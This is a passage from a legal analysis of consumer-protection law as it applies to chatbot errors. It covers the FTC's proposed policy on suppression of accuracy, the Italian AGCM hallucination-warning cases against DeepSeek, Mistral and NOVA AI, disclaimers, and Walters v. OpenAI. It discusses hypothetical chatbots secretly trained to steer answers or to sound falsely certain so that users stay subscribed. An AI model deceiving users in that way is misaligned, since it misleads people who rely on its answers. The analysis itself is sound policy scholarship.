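The obstacle under the EU directive is different, because the directive covers only commercial practices, which must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. In *RLvS* (2013) the Court of Justice held that it did not apply to the publisher of a free newspaper that had printed sponsored articles without labelling them properly, because readers were unlikely to have decided differently about taking the newspaper. A developer could similarly argue that the wrong refund period might affect a decision about the coat but not one about the chatbot. That argument would be much weaker if the developer earned a commission on the coat, because it would then be promoting the sale. Even without a commission, the claim is somewhat easier under Britain's Act, which expressly covers acts relating to the promotion or supply of another trader's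 product.

The wrong dose is the most dangerous of the three answers, and the one the EU test does least to address. A parent who gives a child medicine from the bathroom cupboard has not bought, kept or returned anything, so there is no transactional decision unless the answer sends the parent out for another bottle. Even if the developer fell well short of professional diligence, that is only half of what the claimant must show under the general test. This gap is mostly by design, since the directive leaves the health and safety of products to other laws. American materiality is wider because it includes what consumers do with a product as well as whether they buy it, but the doubts about who made the representation and about free speech remain.

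Unfairness looks more promising for the dose, because nobody has to prove a false claim. The injury is obvious, but it is much less clear whether the parent could reasonably have avoided it. American courts ask whether consumers had reason to expect the harm and the means to avoid it. The parent could have read the leaflet or called a pharmacist, but perhaps had no reason to, because a warning that answers may be wrong appears beside correct doses too. The developer would also point to the benefits of quick medical information for people who cannot easily see a doctor. Much would depend on how the FTC described the practice. Offering health answers at all has large benefits, but giving doses without checking them against a reference has small ones, because a checked answer would be just as useful. The wide spread between models in the clinical study that Klaus and MacCarthy cite supports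 the narrower description. ICLE objects that treating false speech as the injury would again conflict with *Alvarez*, but that objection seems weaker here because the injury is an overdose.

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law could apply to the answer about the dose even without a purchase, if a court treated the answer as the developer's own conduct. A regulator could then seek an order to stop the conduct, or penalties under related provisions. The family would gain less, because a separate rule bars most personal injury claims based on section 18.

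### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on how deception law applies to AI systems. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, and it arrived almost four months late, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. As its title suggests, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mainly addresses the risk that companies might distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. The commission voted 2–0 to publish it for comment until 31 July, according to the agency's press release, FTC (2026).

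At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's policy statement as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final version would not bind courts. The law firm BCLP explains in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency gives, and BCLP finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one.

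The FTC argues that AI companies, in their marketing, have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim at the best output that technology and resources allow. It cites slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and a figure from Anthropic that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI output without checking it. It concludes that consumers reasonably expect a system to pursue what they asked for, and accuracy in particular, unless the company tells them otherwise. This reasoning leads to different results for three kinds of conduct.

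- *Errors from technical limits.* Hallucinations do not in themselves raise a concern under Section 5. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC attributes them to limits of resources as well as of technology. A free chatbot that runs on a smaller, cheaper model and makes more mistakes would therefore probably be lawful, if the company does not pretend otherwise.
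- *Overstated accuracy.* A company may still deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely or how frequent hallucinations are, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). This is established law, which the FTC has already applied to advertised accuracy rates.
- *Undisclosed steering.* A company may deceive consumers if it designs a system to pursue objectives that they did not ask for and would not expect. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

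Deliberate steering and accidental error get very different treatment, even though intent makes no difference to deception, because the outcome depends on the claim the FTC finds in the marketing. If a company has represented only that its system *aims* at accuracy, a hallucination doesn't make that claim false, but secret steering does, whatever the motive. This doesn't help the parent with the wrong dose. A consumer who follows an answer cares whether it is right, and a system that aims at accuracy can still have a very high error rate.

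A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims. According to the FTC's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it prioritises objectives different from those consumers requested or would otherwise expect. The disclosure has to be as persistent and prominent as the impression it corrects, so a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later marketing contradicts. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* adds that boilerplate is unlikely to suffice and that the proposal offers little guidance on what would.

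Such a disclosure would cover what a system is for, unlike the four kinds of notice that deal with AI identity and accuracy. It could fully disclose a chatbot's aims without indicating how often the chatbot gets tax rates wrong.

The theory is most convincing when the hidden objective is money. In 2020 the FTC settled a case against LendEDU, a website that advertised unbiased rankings of lenders while letting companies pay for higher positions. An AI system that recommended medicines or loans because the sellers had paid would be much the same, and few people would defend hiding those payments from users.

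The confident tone of chatbots is a harder case, which the proposal's distinction between technical limits and design does not fully settle. Kalai and colleagues trace part of the hallucination problem to tests that reward guessing, and developers choose how to score their models. A developer that wants the highest test score is still pursuing accuracy of a sort. But suppose the developer finds in its own research that hedged answers mislead fewer people, and it trains the model to sound certain anyway because certainty keeps people subscribed. The resulting errors look like hallucinations to the user, yet the tone serves an objective the user never asked for. Under the FTC's reasoning, that could be steering, though the agency's examples are about politics, not keeping customers.

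### What the objectors dispute

ICLE's main legal objection is that the companies never made the promise that the FTC attributes to them. OpenAI has written that "[a]ccuracy will never reach 100%". Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others warn of errors in their terms, and several tell users to check answers before relying on them. ICLE regards a slogan such as Grok's "truth-seeking AI companion" as probably mere puffery.

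This argument works well against anyone who claims that companies promised perfect answers, but less well against the FTC's narrower claim about aims, because a warning that answers may be wrong does not reveal any deliberate steering by the company. ICLE also concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a deceptive impression. The disclaimers make it hard to treat an ordinary hallucination as deception, but the FTC had already excluded hallucinations from its claim.

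ICLE adds that competition will discipline companies with bad chatbots, since dissatisfied users can switch. It cites Google, which quickly revised its AI tool after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs in 2024. Those outputs were pictures of people, and anyone could see what was wrong with them. Users can't tell just by reading an answer that a refund period or a dose is wrong. Forum AI found large differences in error rates between chatbots, but users could hardly have noticed those differences from the answers.

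EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties organisation, attacks the proposal from the other direction. The FTC had suggested that a company which alters its outputs to comply with a state law against discrimination might thereby deceive consumers. EPIC replies that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, and expect an AI system not to discriminate against them when they apply for a job or a flat. An output that meets those expectations misleads nobody. EPIC goes further and argues that a discriminatory system is itself likely to be unfair under 45(n): people lose housing or work, they usually cannot choose which system screens them, and no benefit outweighs the loss. It wants the FTC to withdraw the statement altogether. (Whether the FTC can override state laws in this way is a separate dispute.)

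EPIC's reply is strong for systems that make decisions about people, where the person affected is often not the one using the system. It applies less to a chatbot's factual answers. If a state law led a developer to alter a true figure, a user who asked for that figure would be unlikely to expect the change, even if they hoped the developer would obey the law. But ICLE, which like the FTC wants national AI rules, points out that the proposal identifies no existing law that requires such a change.

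Both sides make claims about what consumers expect, and neither has much evidence. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but as Sayyed points out, they might do so while assuming that developers balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate, but people can want a rule because they do not trust companies to behave that way already. A survey of what users think a chatbot is trying to do would be more useful than either figure. Sayyed suggests that the FTC use its power to demand information from companies to find this out before it makes the statement final.

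A group of State Attorneys General (2026) argues that there is no neutral, undistorted answer for a company to suppress, because developers have always shaped outputs through the choice of training data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The FTC partly accepts this, conceding that systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect them to. It exempts some refusals and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed considers the exemptions sensible as policy but finds no basis for them in the deception test, because someone who is refused on safety grounds without explanation has also had an undisclosed objective put ahead of their own.

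Sayyed would confine the theory to things that can be checked, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it identified. The FTC could measure a departure from the correct refund period or dose of paracetamol without ruling on anyone's ideology, whereas advice about a marriage has no single accurate version to depart from. But under the proposal, the FTC would treat wrong answers about refund periods or doses as hallucinations and leave them alone, unless the developer had altered the answers on purpose or exaggerated how often it gets them right.

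## Must a provider say that its answers can be wrong?

Under the FTC's proposal, the agency would usually take no action against a company for failing to mention hallucinations. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has been stricter. In 2025 it opened cases against three chatbot companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, alleging that they had not told users clearly enough that answers can be wrong.

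### How silence can mislead

A provider that does not say its answers can be wrong misleads chatbot users only if they would otherwise assume that the answers are always right, and it is not obvious that they do. A used-car dealer who knows that the mileage counter stopped working for three years misleads a buyer by not mentioning it, because buyers assume that the mileage shown is right. The dealer need not mention that tyres wear out, because every driver knows that.

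Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader commits a misleading omission by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed transactional decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it in an unclear, ambiguous or untimely way, also counts as an omission, so a sentence deep in the terms of service may not count as disclosure. Article 7 allows for limits of space and time, but a chat window has room for a one-line warning that answers can be wrong.

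American law is more reluctant to punish silence. The FTC treats half-truths as deceptive, but in *International Harvester* (1984) it declined to treat pure silence that way. The company had not told farmers that hot petrol could spray out of a tractor's fuel tank if they loosened the cap. The FTC reasoned that buyers hold many mistaken beliefs that the seller did nothing to cause. It instead found the silence unfair, because farmers suffered serious burns they could not have foreseen. No federal statute requires chatbots to carry a warning about errors, and New York's governor vetoed a state bill that would have required one.

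### The three Italian cases

The AGCM enforces consumer law as well as competition law. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, and Mistral is the French developer of the chatbot Le Chat. NOVA AI, an app from the Turkish company ScaleUp, passes users' questions to other companies' models. The table gives the promised warnings in translation.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case opened | 2 April 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
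| Chat-window notice at the time | "AI-generated, for reference only" | None | None |
| Promised notice | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more" | "The AI's answers may not be accurate. Check that the information is correct" |
| Promises accepted | 16 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 21 April 2026 |

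DeepSeek's case is the most informative about what a notice must contain, because DeepSeek had one. In its opening letter, quoted at length in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), the AGCM called the words "AI-generated, for reference only" too generic to tell the average consumer that an answer might be inaccurate or invented. That seems right, because an encyclopaedia is also for reference, and people consult it because they trust it. The notice also stayed in English when the whole conversation was in Italian.

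DeepSeek was much franker in its terms of use, where it admitted that outputs might contain errors and told users that outputs "should not be the basis for your further actions or inactions". But an Italian user had to scroll to the bottom of the home page, click a link and read the terms in English to find this. The home, sign-up and login pages carried no warning.

According to AGCM (2025), the decision that closed the case, DeepSeek replied that no AI company has found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It argued that it had met its duty of care by improving its training data and letting its models look up documents before answering. It also considered its users already well enough informed, and pointed out that answers on sensitive subjects carried a second notice, "This response is AI generated, for reference only".

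DeepSeek nevertheless offered four sets of changes. It would put the new notice permanently below the message box, in Italian for users writing in Italian, and repeat it on the sign-up page. Answers to medical, legal and financial questions would carry another line telling users to check their accuracy. The company would translate its terms into Italian, apparently the first time it had adapted the site for a particular country. It would also try to reduce hallucinations by using cleaner training data, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and giving it access to current, authoritative sources.

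The AGCM liked the word "always" in the new notice and the open mention of inaccuracies. It considered the notices sufficient and treated the technical work as a welcome extra, calling it "an experiment" in the self-correction of AI models. DeepSeek has to report that it has carried out the measures, but it does not have to show that its error rate has fallen (PPC Land, 2026). A lower error rate would help a user with a tax question more than any of the notices would, but it is the only promise that nobody can easily check.

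According to the opening letter in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025), Mistral had a help-centre page warning that Le Chat "can occasionally respond with incorrect answers or facts", but desktop users had to go through four screens to find it. The page was apparently available only in English or French. AGCM (2026) reports that Mistral argued Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telephone company Iliad. Mistral also argued that everybody knows AI systems hallucinate, that a pop-up led new users to the terms, and that Le Chat's answers generally suggested checking where necessary. AGCM also reports that Mistral promised a permanent notice, fuller terms in Italian with links from the login and sign-up pages and the app stores, and a translation of the entire website within four months.

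NOVA AI carried no warning, not even in its terms. According to the letter in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), the AGCM inferred that NOVA's answers could be wrong because the chatbots it was built on warned their own users. The case also included a more conventional complaint about how NOVA presented its service. NOVA described itself as "revolutionary" and as built on GPT-4o and Gemini, but free users could get answers only from the smaller GPT-4o mini. If they chose another model, they were offered a subscription. The AGCM suspected that people could not tell what the subscription added to chatbots they could use elsewhere for free. ScaleUp agreed to make clear that NOVA is a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers.

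AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), published on 30 April 2026, announced that the AGCM had closed all three cases on commitments, without finding an infringement. Italian law allows this unless a practice is both manifestly unfair and serious, so the AGCM presumably did not think these practices were both. The commitments bind the companies that made them. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days if it breaks them repeatedly. The law-firm network GALA notes that the DeepSeek decision imposes no direct duty on other AI companies.

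### Search engines and small talk

The AGCM also had to defend its right to hear the cases. Because the practices took place online, it had to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion. AGCOM declined each time, replying that the matter fell under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, which AGCOM enforces in Italy.

AGCOM reasoned that these chatbots work as search engines because they collect material from across the web, combine it with what the model already contains and return one answer. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act gives a chatbot that searches the web as an example of an AI system that can provide an online search engine. AGCOM used nearly the same description for all three companies, although NOVA mostly passes questions to models made by others.

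To show that DeepSeek differs from a search engine, AGCM officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and got results about a song by the singer Dalida. DeepSeek replied that it was fine and asked how they were. The AGCM added that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user turns that function on, and otherwise answers from what it learned in training. These points are true but not very persuasive, because the reply to a greeting is weak evidence for how to classify a chatbot when someone asks it for a tax rate and it searches the web.

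The AGCM's better legal argument was that a regulator must show that a chatbot is an intermediary before classifying it as a search engine, because the Digital Services Act treats search engines as one type of intermediary service. An intermediary is roughly a business that transmits or stores other people's information. AGCOM had instead inferred from the chatbots' resemblance to search engines that they were intermediaries.

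The AGCM did not need to win this argument, because the Digital Services Act expressly leaves consumer law in place. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2018 that the rules on unfair practices stop applying only where a more specific EU rule is incompatible with them. Both laws can require a clear notice at the same time. AGCOM reserved the right to bring its own case, so a chatbot company in Italy may have to satisfy both regulators.

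### Does the AGCM's reasoning hold?

No court has tested the AGCM's argument, because the cases ended in promises. The AGCM reasoned that choosing to use a chatbot is a commercial decision, and that people need to know about hallucinations to make it properly. Without a clear warning, it argued, people decide while wrongly believing that they can rely fully on the answers, and vague notices or terms that are hard to find do not correct that belief.

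Deciding to use a free chatbot probably counts as a commercial decision under consumer law. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* explains that the AGCM relied on Italian judgments applying consumer law to free goods and services. This is easier to apply to NOVA, whose free version led straight to a subscription offer, than to DeepSeek, which told the AGCM that its service was free and open-source and that it did not advertise in Italy. But many free services make money from their users' data or attention, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive treats a decision to keep using a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as transactional. *RLvS*, the free newspaper case, differs because the missing label there concerned advertisers' products, while the missing information here concerns the chatbot that the consumer is deciding whether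 to use.

The AGCM argued that the omission could also affect what people do with the answers in matters such as health, money and law. This harm is plausible, but some of those decisions, such as how much medicine to give a child, are not transactional.

Mistral's objection that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes is much more damaging, and the decision does not answer it. Under the directive, the average consumer is reasonably well informed. By the summer of 2025, newspapers had been reporting on hallucinations for more than two years, and anyone who used a chatbot regularly had probably noticed errors. Such a person is unlikely to have thought the answers *fully* reliable, as the AGCM assumed in its letters, and the decisions cite no survey showing that consumers did. The figure that consumers accept more than 90% of AI output without checking doesn't prove it, because people also skip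 checks on things they know can be wrong.

The AGCM could have claimed, more modestly, that people may know chatbots err but think errors are rare or occur only on obscure subjects. Few users would guess error rates as high as those Forum AI found. But the notices the AGCM accepted would not correct this mistake, because "may contain inaccuracies" is equally true of a chatbot that is wrong once in a thousand answers and of one that is wrong in a third of them. The notices would correct only the belief that chatbots never err, which hardly anyone holds.

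Some users, however, are new to chatbots, and the directive lets an authority judge a practice by its effect on a vulnerable group if the trader could foresee that effect. People also forget that answers can be wrong when they read a fluent one, so a line below the message box might work as a reminder. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it does. The AGCM judged the notices by their wording, language, colour, type size and links, and did not test them on users.

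In its letters, the AGCM also described the consumer's decision as choosing DeepSeek, Mistral or NOVA *instead of their competitors*. A general warning cannot help with that choice, because every competitor's chatbot makes mistakes too and most carry a similar warning. Someone comparing chatbots would need to know that one makes errors three or four times as often as another. On the AGCM's description of the decision, the material information looks more like a reliability figure than a general warning.

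The complaint about language and placement is the strongest part of the case. A company that thinks a fact is important enough to put in its terms will find it hard to defend showing that fact only in English to people who are chatting in Italian. Most users may already know about hallucinations, but those who don't are probably the least likely to look through four screens to find out.

### What the AI Act requires

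The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly does not address wrong answers from ordinary chatbots. Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's obligations for these chatbots as minimal, and BDK Advokati concludes that the Act itself would not have required DeepSeek or ScaleUp to tell users about hallucinations.

Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. It is obvious to almost anyone who opens DeepSeek, so the article may require no notice from DeepSeek. The requirement matters more for a shop's help desk or a support email signed with a person's name.

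Articles 13 and 15 do require information about accuracy, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. The provider must design the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how it was measured. Those instructions go to the deployer, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for private purposes. A bank would learn how often its credit-scoring system is wrong, but these articles would not require anyone to tell the loan applicants it refused.

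Article 53 separately requires companies that make general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them, but not for the people who ask the models questions. The drafters evidently thought that information about reliability could be useful.

The identity notice has applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to make implementation gradual, provide legal certainty and lower compliance costs, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025). In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay these rules until 2 December 2027 for the main list of high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

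### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The regulation would keep the directive's general test and its rules on misleading actions and omissions, but would apply directly in every member state without national laws to implement it. The argument the AGCM made against DeepSeek would therefore still be available, and it would rest on the same wording in all 27 member states.

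The new AI rules that have attracted attention deal with risks other than wrong answers. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that Articles 26 and 27 cover AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that a leaked draft also had provisions on chatbots that simulate personal relationships. A duty to warn that answers can be wrong would still have to come from the general rule on omissions.

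Enforcement would change more, because the Commission could itself investigate infringements that are widespread across the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a large developer, that is a far bigger threat than the Italian maximum of €10 million for a broken promise. But Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

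In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes much of the EU proposal but objects that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. The objection is about online manipulation, but it also applies to hallucination warnings, because a notice telling people to always check an answer leaves them with the work they used the chatbot to avoid.

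### India, China and South Korea

India has come closest to requiring a general warning. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry issued an advisory saying that companies should get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models, and should label their output as possibly wrong. Two weeks later, after the industry protested, the ministry issued a second version that dropped the call for permission but kept the label. It suggested a pop-up in which users would acknowledge that answers might be unreliable. The ministry did not define "under-tested", and lawyers doubt that an advisory can create new obligations.

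China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, to disclose the intended users and uses of their services, and to guide users towards a "scientific and rational" understanding of the technology. DeepSeek's English terms echo this wording, telling users to "recognize and use generative artificial intelligence technology scientifically and rationally". Under a more specific technical standard from 2024, providers should publish their service's limitations somewhere easy to find, such as the home page or the user agreement. The AGCM would accept the home page, but its reasoning about DeepSeek implies that the user agreement alone would not be enough. The Hangzhou Internet Court also counted notices about inaccuracy in the provider's favour when it dismissed Liang's claim.

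South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to Article 50 of the EU AI Act. A company must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI, and must label the output. As in the EU, a company can comply without telling users that its chatbot makes mistakes.

### What chatbots display now

Most large developers display a general warning without being ordered to. ChatGPT has for years shown the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." below its message box, and Gemini and Claude have used similar ones. The notice Mistral promised is nearly identical to ChatGPT's apart from the name. The AGCM in effect made this common practice compulsory for three companies that had not adopted it properly.

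Warnings inside the answers, by contrast, have become rarer, at least in medicine. A team led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford put 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images to models released between 2022 and 2025 by OpenAI, Google and about a dozen other developers. The researchers counted answers in which the model stated that it was not qualified to give medical advice. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count. The share fell from 26% for the 2022 models to 1% for the 2025 models, according to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. Google's models included the most disclaimers, and DeepSeek's included none.

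*Curbside Chatbots* shows that disclaimers have not vanished from all models. Counting disclaimers in models' answers also misses any notice that the app adds around the answer. That may be why the Stanford team found no disclaimers from DeepSeek, while DeepSeek told the AGCM that it already marked answers on sensitive subjects. The words "for reference only" would not have met the researchers' definition anyway. Nor would DeepSeek's promised line telling Italian users to check the accuracy of medical answers, because it does not state that the chatbot is unqualified to give medical advice.

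## Can a disclaimer excuse a wrong answer?

If someone loses money on a wrong answer and complains, the developer will almost certainly point to its warnings. A warning might change what a reasonable person understands, so that the answer misleads nobody. It might be a contract term that limits what the developer has to pay. Or it might show that the developer took care. Each of these uses has its own legal test, and a warning can meet one test and fail the others.

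### Qualifying a claim and contradicting it

*.com Disclosures* (2013), written by FTC staff, explains the American rule for advertisements. A disclosure can qualify or limit a claim, but it cannot cure a false one. If it contradicts a claim that matters to buyers, the company has to change the claim. For example, a company can add "on orders over $30" to an offer of "free delivery", because the note only narrows the offer, but it cannot add "delivery costs $5", which contradicts it.

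Consumers must actually notice and understand even a genuine qualification, so no type size is enough by itself. FTC staff consider how close the disclosure is to the claim, how prominent it is, whether consumers can miss it, whether anything distracts from it, whether it needs repeating and whether its audience will understand it. Companies should assume that people do not read the whole screen, and should not put a necessary disclosure only in the terms of use.

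Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot with the headline "Expert answers to your tax and health questions". The ad also has a line in small grey type at the bottom: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

Some readers will take the headline to mean that qualified people write or check the answers, and others that the software is as good as an expert. Both readings are reasonable, and FTC staff expect a company to have evidence for every reasonable reading. If no qualified person is involved, the headline is false under the first reading. The footer might correct that impression for readers who see it, but it would have to contradict the headline to do so.

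On the other reading, the footer makes little difference. Experts also make mistakes, so "AI can make mistakes" does not indicate that the chatbot falls short of expert quality. The headline is false if the chatbot is much less accurate than a tax adviser, and the footer does not correct that false impression. If the chatbot is as accurate, the headline is true without the footer.

Printing the disclaimer in larger type would not change this. A useful qualification would tell readers which answers fall short of expert quality, and FTC staff prefer companies to put such limits in the claim itself. For example, a company could defend the claim "Income tax answers as accurate as an adviser's" if good tests supported it, and the claim does not cover health answers.

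The warning below a chatbot's message box is a slightly different case because it applies to the answers, not to an advertisement. A correct page on Air Canada's website contradicted its chatbot, but that did not protect the airline from liability. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a general warning to trust every answer less, and it does not contradict any particular one. The company's defence is that a reasonable user would therefore not have believed the wrong answer.

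### *Walters v. OpenAI*

That defence has succeeded once, in a case about defamation, which means false statements that damage someone's reputation. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that connected the radio host Mark Walters with embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

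The first was that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not access the internet and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, according to the law firm Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). OpenAI's terms of use also warned of inaccurate answers. Riehl was on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. Within 90 minutes he knew that it had invented the accusation.

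The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that it was careless to release a chatbot known to hallucinate, but the court replied that his reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. An expert for OpenAI testified that its efforts to prevent errors and warn users were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. He also admitted that he had suffered no damage.

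In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman considers the case too weak to settle much. He adds that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such claims. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, defends the court's reasoning because it gives companies an incentive to warn users repeatedly and reduce errors.

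Several parts of the court's reasoning fit consumer law badly. The court considered what someone with Riehl's knowledge would have believed, whereas the test in deception law is what ordinary members of the audience would believe. Riehl could tell that an accusation against a colleague was suspicious, but the seller of shares who got an outdated tax rate had asked because they did not know the rate.

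ChatGPT also warned Riehl that it could not access the internet. This was a good answer-level cue because it gave him a reason to doubt the summary he had asked for. That warning would not apply to a chatbot that can search the web, so its users may see only the general warning. The ruling does not settle whether a general warning alone would have been enough.

Walters also lost because the only reader in the case did not believe the summary. In a consumer case, the claimant has normally believed the answer and acted on it. A regulator enforcing the law on deception does not have to prove carelessness or actual loss, so the other two grounds would not help the company.

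A developer could reply that every reasonable consumer now knows what Riehl knew about hallucinations. That is probably true of regular users. But the Georgia court's reasonable user would not have believed the summary without trying to verify it. If that standard applied to every chatbot answer, no answer could mislead a reasonable person, and a shop could let its chatbot misstate refund periods if it displayed the warning. The Munich court refused to go that far for Google's AI Overviews, even assuming that users know not to trust AI blindly.

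The ruling is more likely to influence claims like Moffatt's, which do depend on carelessness and reasonable reliance.

### Terms that limit what the company pays

OpenAI's consumer terms are the *Europe Terms of Use* for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and the *Terms of Use* (2026) for the rest of the world. Both tell users not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information" and to evaluate it for accuracy before using it, but they otherwise differ sharply.

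| | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Quality promised | "Reasonable skill and care" | None; the service comes "as is" |
| Risk of using answers | No "sole risk" clause | At the user's "sole risk" |
| Cap on damages | None for consumers | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Disputes | Local courts | Arbitration, except small claims |

Under the worldwide terms, a subscriber who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even if a wrong answer cost them thousands. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, but the cap would still apply as far as local law allows.

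European law probably explains most of the difference. Under the European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993), a standard term is unfair if it tilts the contract significantly against the consumer and breaches good faith. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract normally still applies. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for death or injury and those that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the company performs badly.

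Britain's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* has the same basic test and applies it to notices as well as contract terms. It also bans any term or notice that excludes liability for death or injury caused by negligence. People are not treated as having accepted a risk merely because they knew about such a notice. A disclaimer would therefore not remove a family's claim if a developer's negligence led a parent to give a child an overdose.

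A developer might argue that the "do not rely" clause only describes the product as software that produces useful but fallible text. Both laws exempt terms that define the main subject of the contract, if the wording is plain. In Britain, the exemption also requires that the term be prominent and not on the Act's list of suspect terms. "Answers may be wrong" might count as a description, but "You use answers at your sole risk" would be open to challenge because it shifts the loss to the user.

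The Competition and Markets Authority makes a similar distinction in its guidance, *Unfair contract terms* (2026). A gym that tells members they use its machines entirely at their own risk is likely to be acting unfairly, because the words also cover accidents that are the gym's fault. But the gym may tell members to follow the instructions and ask staff if they are unsure. Under the guidance, the fairness rules also apply to free digital content, so a developer cannot avoid them by charging nothing.

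By that standard, OpenAI's sentence about a sole source of truth is probably fair as a warning. The duty to evaluate every output is more doubtful. It is sensible advice, but it would work as an exclusion of liability if OpenAI used it to refuse compensation to anyone who had not checked. The CMA thinks a consumer who skips a precaution should not lose all redress when the trader was negligent, especially if the precaution is onerous. It also says traders should not expect buyers to find faults that are not obvious, and an outdated tax rate is not obvious to someone asking what the rate is.

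The European liability clause is oddly generous to users. If OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it disclaims responsibility for losses except those that result from its breach of the terms or were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. A tax penalty caused by a wrong answer seems foreseeable, especially since OpenAI warns in the same document that answers may be wrong. Under both the directive and the British Act, the consumer gets the benefit of any doubt about what a term means. But the clause only limits what OpenAI disclaims, so the seller of shares would still need a legal ground for the claim, most likely that OpenAI had broken its promise of reasonable skill and care.

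Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, are more critical. They read the November 2025 consumer terms of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. None gave any assurance of accuracy, and all made the user liable for outputs, particularly if a third party complained. Pandit and colleagues consider such terms potentially unfair under the directive, because users carry the liability while the company controls the model. Their objection is strong against "as is" clauses and terms that make users liable for what a model writes, but weaker against OpenAI's present European terms, which promise skill and care and have no "as is" clause. DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law wherever the user lived, but choosing foreign law does not remove the directive's protection if the contract has a close connection with the EU.

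EU rules on digital content restrict disclaimers further where a chatbot falls short of what users can reasonably expect.

### Care when users ignore the notice

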